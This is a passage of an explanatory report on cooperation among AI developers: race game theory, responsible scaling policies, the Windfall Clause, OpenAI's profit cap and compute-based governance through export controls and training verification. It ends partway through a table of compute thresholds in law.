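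If B holds back, A gets 8 by cutting corners and 6 by holding back. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Trust alone doesn't help, because even if A is certain that B will hold back, A still gets 2 more by cutting corners.

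Suppose A believes that B will hold back with probability p. A's expected payoff is 6p + 0(1 − p) from holding back and 8p + 2(1 − p) from cutting corners. The second sum simplifies to 6p + 2, so cutting corners has the higher expected payoff whatever the value of p. Anyone who wants A to cooperate therefore has to change the payoffs so that holding back has the higher one.

| Change to the game | How likely B must be to hold back before A will |
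|---|---|
| None | A never holds back |
| Customers punish a company that cuts corners alone (8 becomes 5) | More than 67% |
| Holding back together brings larger gains, say from public confidence in AI (6 becomes 9) | More than 67% |
| Both of these changes | More than 33% |
| A regulator fines any company that cuts corners (8 becomes 5, and 2 becomes −1) | A always holds back |

Once customers punish a developer that cuts corners alone, either of two further changes lowers the required trust from 67% to 50%. One is to raise the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1. The other is to lower each developer's payoff when both cut corners from 2 to 1.

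In the three middle rows, the companies can settle on either both holding back or both cutting corners, depending on how much they trust each other. Promises and openness could make a difference in these rows, while the fine in the last row works without any trust.

Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish a rival later for cutting corners. Askell and colleagues thought this made cooperation easier than in the one-round game. But they noted that very fast progress would make the race more like a single round again. If so, cooperation would be at its most fragile as AI was becoming most dangerous.

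In 2019 there were some grounds for hope that developers would cooperate. Many had signed common principles, technology workers had protested about how their employers' products were used, and OpenAI was experimenting with the staged release of GPT-2. Other industries had also regulated themselves, though with mixed results. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through a joint institute, which most observers consider more successful than the chemical industry's equivalent. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders.

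The authors acknowledged that their model does not account for companies that cooperate only partly, cut corners without meaning to, or misread what a rival is doing. They also noted that coming first may be worth less than the model assumes, because latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes.

### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Askell and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, that companies be more open with one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier presented a model that gave a reason to be careful about this. In the model, each team has a random skill score and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its final score is its skill minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest final score builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as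 it should. A winner that chose 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and skill scores can range from 0 to 2. The formulas put the chance of a disaster at zero if neither team knows any skill score, even its own, at 33% if each team knows only its own score, and at 42% if both teams know both scores.

Knowing more is harmful here because teams can tell when it is worthwhile to skimp on safety. A team that knows it is weak can win only by skimping, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to skimp to stay ahead. But when hostility between teams is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for every team to know all the scores than to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also found that reducing hostility always lowers the risk, and that having fewer teams usually does.

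The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Askell and her co-authors mainly wanted companies to learn how careful their rivals were. Ideally, a company would reveal its precautions without revealing its progress. This is hard because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon also shows how good it is at biology.

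Developers can no longer be kept ignorant of their rivals' capabilities, because companies sell their models and anyone can compare them. Such ignorance may not be desirable either. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, argued in *Principles for the AGI Race* that developers should find out how close their rivals are, or they may end up racing when no rival is close. The teams in Armstrong's model never make this mistake, because they always judge the odds correctly. A real company that wrongly believes a rival is close behind would become safer by learning the truth.

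### The Charter's promise to help a rival

The boldest proposal came from OpenAI, whose Charter of April 2018 said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

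Both models suggest that such a promise could help, because it leaves fewer teams in the race and makes losing less bad for the loser, who joins the winner. But the promise bound only OpenAI, which also kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI.

In November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to replace him and perhaps merge the two companies. Amodei declined both offers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, later testified that Anthropic had at first shown "excitement" about merging, The Information reported. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he said the talks collapsed over "practical obstacles", and Helen Toner, another director, disputed his claim that she had suggested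 the merger. The board was looking for a new chief executive, and there is no sign that anyone invoked the Charter or thought Anthropic was about to build AGI, so the episode only slightly resembled the Charter's promise in action.

The trigger is closer to being met in 2026. If AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, Anthropic may well have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic is also the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious rival. But OpenAI's own models are roughly as good, so OpenAI can reasonably answer that nobody is about to get there first. The main defect of the promise is that it applies only when a rival has a clear lead, whereas a race is most dangerous when the competitors are level.

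Saunders thought the clause mostly unrealistic. In early 2023, OpenAI still cited it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the things giving the company good incentives. Altman (2026) leaves it out of *Our principles*, where he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside for anyone. That may be right in practice, but OpenAI still had the Charter, including the clause, on its website in June 2026.

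### Claims that outsiders can check

A company that promises to be careful gives its rivals little reason to relax if they can't tell whether it keeps its word. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) set out to fix this. They pointed out that air passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, inspectors and technical standards behind the aircraft, not because of its publicity about safety. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether they followed them.

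The report made ten recommendations, of which five matter most for competition between developers:

- Outside audits. Independent auditors would see a company's secrets in confidence and report whether its claims about safety were true. Nobody knew yet who should pay for them.
- Red teaming. People playing the part of attackers would look for ways to misuse a system or make it fail. Developers would share their methods, and perhaps the red teams themselves.
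- Bounties. A company would pay strangers who found safety flaws or bias in its models, as software companies already paid for security holes.
- Incident sharing. Developers would report accidents and near misses to a common database. Since the embarrassment falls on whoever reports and the benefit goes to everyone, a trusted third party would remove the names.
- Hardware records. At least one laboratory would measure in detail how much computing power a single project used, to find out whether others could do the same.

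These measures could raise each company's estimate of p, the probability that its rival is holding back. Brundage and colleagues did not think they would be enough, because some important claims can't be checked and governments would still have to give companies the right incentives. The last measure also has the drawback that Armstrong's model predicts, since an exact record of a rival's computing power is a good indicator of the rival's progress.

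### What developers took up

Developers have adopted parts of this programme, mostly since ChatGPT made AI a political subject.

| Date | Step | What developers did or promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 on | Outside evaluators | Some let METR or government institutes test models, in some cases before release | The evaluators, with whatever access the company allows |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven American companies promised internal and external testing before release, and to share information about risks | No official body |
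| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry group to share safety practices | Nobody outside the group |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies and say which risks would make them stop | No official body, though anyone can read the policies |
| Summer 2025 | Cross-testing | OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results | Each other |
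| November 2026 | Paris Call | Ten companies, with six countries, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Nobody yet |

Only the outside evaluations and the cross-testing let someone other than the developer examine a model under an agreement. The cross-testing is the closest so far to what the cooperation papers proposed, because direct rivals took part. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 came closest to an audit because METR saw internal data, although Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

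Red teaming is now routine at the leading companies, and Anthropic's bounty programme has hundreds of participants. Companies have done much less to share incidents, which the Paris Call still treats as something for the future. Hardware records have become less open in one respect. OpenAI, which employed several of the people who recommended such records in 2020, later kept the computing power used for GPT-4 secret.

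### Promises to halt

The most ambitious of the voluntary commitments are responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises to test its models for specified dangers and to stop if it lacks the safeguards to handle them. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that people could support such policies whether or not they thought it was too early to worry, provided the tests were accurate enough. Development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared and continue otherwise.

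Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It set out levels of capability, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic was offering to hold back alone, which has the worst payoff in the first table if nobody follows. It hoped that other developers would copy the policy and that governments would step in before the safeguards became too expensive for one company.

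Anthropic's policy partly succeeded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, as its policy required.

The policies also changed what people could argue for inside a company. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's framework did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated a critical danger. He also recalls a senior executive asking him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI added a promise not to release such a model until it had reduced the risk. The chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers on whether it had done so.

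On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. The tests did not give clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were out before such studies could finish.
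2. Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
3. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company. They could include protecting a model from the best state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible.

Competition was also part of the reasoning. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations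 only where it can be confident that the relevant competitors are doing so too. Its main rivals also loosened their pledges.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. A commenter on LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise as depending on what rivals did, and argued that the policy could have said so from the start if that was the intention. One of the people who wrote METR's original proposal concluded in 2026 that halting in response to test results was unlikely to work, partly because most of the policies that followed Anthropic's were looser and many did not mention withdrawing a model.

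The first of Anthropic's reasons is the strongest, because the promise depended on METR's condition that tests be accurate, and that condition was not met. The argument from competition is less convincing as something Anthropic learned later. It was already obvious in 2023 that a company holding back alone would lose ground, and Anthropic concedes that it had not yet had to face that situation. A promise to hold back if rivals did would have been weaker, but Anthropic would have been more likely to keep it.

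Such a promise still requires companies to know what their rivals are doing, and few of the checks proposed in 2020 are good enough for that. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and it is met if Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models. The policy then calls for more security research, closer monitoring and an outside review, but not a halt.

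### The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei followed in November with proposals for legislation and a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

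Askell and her co-authors assumed that many AI companies would prefer a safer pace if their rivals kept to it too. The September call is good evidence for this assumption, especially because Musk and Altman had faced each other in court that spring. But it is much weaker evidence that the companies will act on the preference. In the first payoff table, both companies would truthfully say that they prefer a payoff of 6 to one of 2, yet both would still cut corners.

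Distrust between the companies is one explanation for why the letter was addressed to a government, and antitrust law may be another. Competitors who agree to develop a product more slowly risk breaking antitrust law, and Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that even sharing research plans could cause legal trouble. A government could remove both obstacles with a rule that applies to every developer, like the fine in the second table. Askell and her co-authors had listed legal penalties among their remedies, so asking a government for them is consistent with the original plan. But the request does count against the more hopeful version of that plan, in which promises between developers could be enough.

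The Paris Call, which opened for signature on 9 November, gave companies a chance to do more than state a preference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google did not sign, although the head of its AI laboratory had backed the call for a slowdown two months earlier.

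## The Windfall Clause and other plans to share AI profits

The Windfall Clause was an attempt to turn the Asilomar principle on shared prosperity into a contract. An AI company would sign it while it was still an ordinary size, and would owe large sums only if its profits became enormous relative to the world economy.

The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a company promising to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost almost nothing, because any particular company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling. Researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI developed this into a full proposal. A short version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), presented it as a way to start a debate, not as a "bullet-proof solution".

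### A promise made while it is cheap

The full report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), estimated what the promise would cost. Its example was a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year for ever under the report's sample schedule. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments had a present value of about $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them would cost about $650 million. After adjusting for inflation, that was only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave that year.

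In return, the company could immediately expect goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring researchers who care about such commitments, and less risk that a government would seize its assets or tax it heavily. Companies have offered money for this last reason before. A Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs made such large profits that they became a political liability, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

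The clause's low expected cost was also meant to help companies defend it against shareholder lawsuits. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, give directors wide latitude over donations as long as the amount is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge a promise by its expected cost on the day the company makes it. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for a company worth about $100 million, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

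The same calculation shows why the company had to make the promise early. If it instead had a 10% chance of the payments starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $170 billion, roughly 260 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive for this reason.

### What companies would owe today

The sample schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band. The dollar figures below are based on world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

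| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included it so that a company would get used to paying and find it harder to claim later that it had never meant to be bound. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profits, at about 0.06% of world output, were too small.

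Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would now owe money under the Clause too. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would come to $261 billion, or about 0.22% of world output. Nvidia would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $141 billion, or about $1.4 billion. It returned twenty times that to its shareholders in the same quarter. The Clause counts profit before tax, so the actual bill would be higher, at about $1.9 billion if tax takes a sixth of the profit.

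Nvidia would have to earn 4.6 times as much to reach $1.2 trillion, the level at which O'Keefe and colleagues start to call profits a windfall. It would then owe $10.8 billion, less than 1% of its profit. The amount owed rises quickly after that, and a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion. Shared equally among everyone alive, that comes to about $30 each. The money could do a great deal of good if it went to the poorest people, but it would not replace anyone's wages.

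Most developers of the best models are much further from paying. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in 2025, and neither would owe anything until its profits passed $120 billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned more than $130 billion after tax in 2025, mainly from advertising. It would owe a small amount, because the schedule counts all of a group's profits, not just those from AI.

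### Objections and replies

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would try hard to avoid paying. It might book the profits in a subsidiary that never signed the clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of the whole group. It might try to pay the money to shareholders first, but a company may not pay dividends out of money it legally owes to someone else. It might also sell its AI to a company that had not signed. The sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose money on the sale unless the buyer paid at least what the AI was worth to the seller.

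The reply about sales works less well if the company sells a promising project years before anyone knows its value. A court would have to decide how much the beneficiaries had lost, and might well decide they had lost very little. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series on the Clause in common-law countries, treats the lack of good remedies for a breach as the most serious legal problem. American contract law implies a duty of good faith that could block some evasions, but English courts have usually been hostile to such duties. In the one recent case where the Court of Appeal considered a good-faith clause written into a contract, it held that the clause covered only two specific areas of the agreement.

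The series suggests opening the contract with a statement of its purpose and forbidding particular tricks. For example, the company might have to give a day's notice before exchanging its intellectual property for shares, which would leave time to ask a court to stop the exchange. The parties could also choose another country's law to govern the contract.

Under competition law, if several AI companies signed and publicly urged others to join them, the British regulator might treat this as collusion, which would make all the agreements void in English law. The series considers this unlikely, but still advises companies not to publicise loudly that they have signed. Companies that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill that was supposed to make signing worthwhile.

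Investors might also prefer a company that had not signed, which would make it harder for the more public-spirited developers to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted this concern as valid and suggested paying the beneficiaries in shares instead of cash and giving new investors a senior claim on the windfall. In an online discussion of the proposal, *FHI Report*, a former equity analyst argued that no such arrangement would work. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by issuing shares, and one that owes shares can buy the same number back for cash, so the form of payment makes little difference. A senior claim helps investors only in a bankruptcy, when the company would owe nothing under the Clause anyway.

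The analyst thought that exempting new shares would reassure investors but make the Clause useless. Three founders starting a company could sign it, sell exempt shares in every funding round until the Clause covered only about 1% of the company, and then buy back that 1%. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably to create a special class of shares at signing, when they would be worth little, and hold them in trust. This would make the promise harder to escape, but investors would still give up part of the windfall.

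The analyst also warned that the Clause would discourage useful investment. A project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a corporate tax of 25% and a Clause payment of 50%. But only a company with profits above $12 trillion would pay the 50% rate. With a Clause payment of 20%, the project would still return 11%, and below the windfall threshold the Clause would make almost no difference. O'Keefe conceded that some innovation would be lost but thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss.

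*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the company's chief executive would in practice decide how to spend the money. If a founder owns 10% of a company that pays the top rate, the founder's share of the profits falls from 10% to 5%, but he or she may get to direct the 50% that the company gives away to favoured causes. A founder with strong political views might well prefer this. Rival founders with different views would then race harder to prevent that, whereas supporters of the Clause had hoped that sharing the profits would make losing the race less painful.

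One commenter objected that O'Keefe's sample designs pay the money into a trust outside the company's control. The critic answered that managers would have a large say in how the trust was set up, and knew of no company that had made such a promise and then created a binding trust. A good remedy would be to name the beneficiaries in the contract. If the contract required an equal payment to everyone on Earth, executives couldn't choose who got the money.

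O'Keefe and colleagues said they would welcome a government tax on the windfall. But they did not think a global tax was politically feasible, and a national tax mainly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the Clause a "middle-ground approach" because taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories capture most of the profits.

### OpenAI's profit cap

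No frontier developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The idea had a good chance at OpenAI, which helped to fund the 2020 report and employed O'Keefe by the time it came out. OpenAI had also already adopted a similar measure in 2019, when it capped the returns of its for-profit subsidiary's first investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that. Unlike the Clause, the cap did not depend on the size of the world economy, so it could take effect long before the company earned a windfall.

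In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which has a social mission but can pay its investors without limit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value reached a set level. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion.

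As chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor argued for the change in *Built to benefit everyone*. He said the Foundation would have major resources before AGI arrived, and its stake would be worth more the better the company did. To see what the Foundation gave up, consider an example with invented figures. Suppose the caps had limited payouts to all of OpenAI's investors to $1 trillion in total.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share with 26% of the stock |
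|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off with the shares unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. Above that, it would have received more under the old profit cap, and far more in the extreme case that worried Bostrom and O'Keefe. In the restructuring, the non-profit gave up most of its claim on a windfall in exchange for shares that make it rich in the more likely futures.

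At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started that year with about $14 million. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, though it had owned the new shares for only two months. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it. Approvals at that pace would come to just under 1% of its assets a year. The Foundation also plans to spend $25 billion on medical research and AI safety, according to The Decoder.

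Most of this wealth is on paper, and its value depends on OpenAI's success. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of critics, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". This is much the same worry as the one about chief executives and the Windfall Clause, except that the Foundation already holds its wealth.

### Later pledges and public funds

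In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge has no threshold, so it doesn't depend on a windfall, but it covers only the founders' wealth, not what other shareholders earn. O'Keefe and colleagues had cited similar promises as precedents. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to give away more than half of their wealth, but the promise isn't legally binding. The Founders Pledge legally binds technology entrepreneurs to give part of what they make when they sell their shares.

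The 2020 report sketched a body called the Windfall Trust, which would receive the money and distribute it. A non-profit of that name now studies how to share the gains from AI and works mainly on public policy. The companies have also begun to suggest that governments distribute the gains. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among several ideas for discussion. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a share in the growth from AI.

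Norway has long done this with its oil revenue, and its fund already held more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. Unlike the Clause, a public fund does not need each company's consent and can own shares in any industry that turns out to profit from AI. Its main drawback is that it would probably serve only the citizens of one rich country, leaving people in countries without an AI industry with nothing.

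### Whether the assumptions held

O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that companies would be most willing to promise to share profits before the money arrived. OpenAI's history fits this, since it accepted a profit cap when it was small and dropped it once investors valued it in the hundreds of billions. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, made their pledge public when they were already very rich. Companies also did not adopt the Clause in 2020, when it would have cost them very little, perhaps because few customers or employees were asking for it. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves said they were not very confident that anyone should adopt it.

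The plan also depended on companies keeping their promises once the money came. OpenAI's cap lasted six years, which is discouraging, but it was easier to undo than a Windfall Clause would have been. The non-profit that stood to gain from the cap also controlled the company, so it could agree to exchange its claim for shares. Under the Clause, the company would owe the money to an outside body that could refuse such an exchange and go to court, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough to make the company pay.

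The assumption that profits would collect in a few AI developers has been wrong so far. A few companies have made most of the profits, as O'Keefe and colleagues feared, but the largest share has gone to Nvidia, which makes chips. Competition between developers, including those that give their models away, has left much of the remaining benefit with customers. This could change if one developer gets far enough ahead to charge what it likes. For now, a contract signed only by OpenAI and Anthropic would raise nothing. The Windfall Clause defines an AI firm as one that builds or uses AI capable of earning a windfall, which arguably leaves out a company that sells the chips. A broader definition would be easy to write, but Nvidia has less reason to sign now than it did in 2020, when its profits were a small fraction of today's.

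## Early proposals to govern AI through computing power

Governments can restrict the chips used to train AI without developers' consent, whereas a Windfall Clause binds only companies that agree to it. From 2018, several researchers argued that chips gave governments their best means of monitoring AI development and, if necessary, limiting it. Governments have acted on this idea more than on any other early plan. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that identify the most powerful models by the amount of compute used to train them.

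### Why chips looked like a good point of control

The argument begins with the claim that more capable AI takes more compute to train. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in power every two years, would have given only a sevenfold increase. Few organisations could afford to keep up with such growth, so a government would need to monitor only a few to find any that might build dangerous AI.

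Anyone can copy a program or a dataset and send it abroad in seconds, but a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that regulators could therefore monitor hardware more easily than software or data.

Finally, very few companies can make these chips. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that a specialised AI chip could be a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor, which they equated with 26 years of progress under Moore's law. A country without such chips could not make up for them by buying older ones. CSET's 2021 papers traced the supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced chips, and ASML of the Netherlands made all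 the machines that print their finest features. Khan recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) later brought together the case for governing AI through compute. Governments can detect compute, measure it, and keep it from particular people, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree.

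Hwang doubted that the advantage would last, because new methods might let AI learn from far fewer examples and so need less computing. People worried about losing access to chips would have a reason to develop those methods. The growth rate OpenAI had reported did not last. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* estimated that the largest training runs had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. In 2022, CSET's *AI and Compute* warned that at the old rate a single model would cost more than US annual GDP within a few years.

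Growth then picked up again. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading models grew fourfold to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, while OpenAI's figure of a doubling every 3.4 months implies more than elevenfold. OpenAI overestimated the rate, but the leading models kept needing more compute, which mattered more for the plan.

### Proposals to monitor and verify training

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI as they already measure inflation and traffic. They gave most space to testing systems on the market for bias and other harms and to tracking research progress. Compute was one of several inputs they thought governments should watch, along with talent, data and money. Officials could estimate it from published papers, and the proposal did not include privileged access to companies' internal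 information. Such estimates were only possible while developers published the figures, and OpenAI stopped publishing them with GPT-4.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for people who might lie. Suppose two countries agree not to train certain kinds of model. Neither can tell from outside whether a data centre is keeping to the agreement, because harmless and forbidden training use the same hardware. Shavit proposed three measures that would work together:

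1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of part of the neural network that the chip is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors check that repeating the run from this record would really produce the saved copies.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the chips. Suppose a company owns 50,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 2%, for a forbidden run. If all 1,000 have saved a copy, an inspector who examines 150 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

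Shavit took the idea from nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. He acknowledged gaps in his scheme. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them. The scheme would not cover small training runs on gaming hardware. Once somebody had trained a forbidden model, others could copy it without being detected. He listed technical problems that researchers would have to solve first, and no government has yet put the system into practice.

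### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped most sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted their own sales of tools, as CSET had recommended. The US rule covered chips that both calculated and exchanged data above set speeds, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed threshold, which brought the H800 under the ban. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

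In January 2025, a few days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, under which close allies could buy freely and most other countries faced limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies.

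In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in return for 25% of an unspecified sum. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the chips went from Taiwan to the United States for testing, and the government collected its 25% as an import tariff when they arrived. American law forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports, so the arrangement may be illegal. But Nvidia had little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse the licences.

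China turned out to be a bigger obstacle to chip sales than the United States. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200 chips ended up in storage in Hong Kong. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the previous quarter and had now stopped shipping them, but gave no reason for stopping.

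That same week BIS tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre in any country if it provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of computing performance (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. The new rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

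The controls have also begun to cover AI models. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators count it in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The main thresholds so far are 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and none of them bans models that exceed it.

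| Law | Threshold | Duty above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025 and powers to fine developers in August 2026 |
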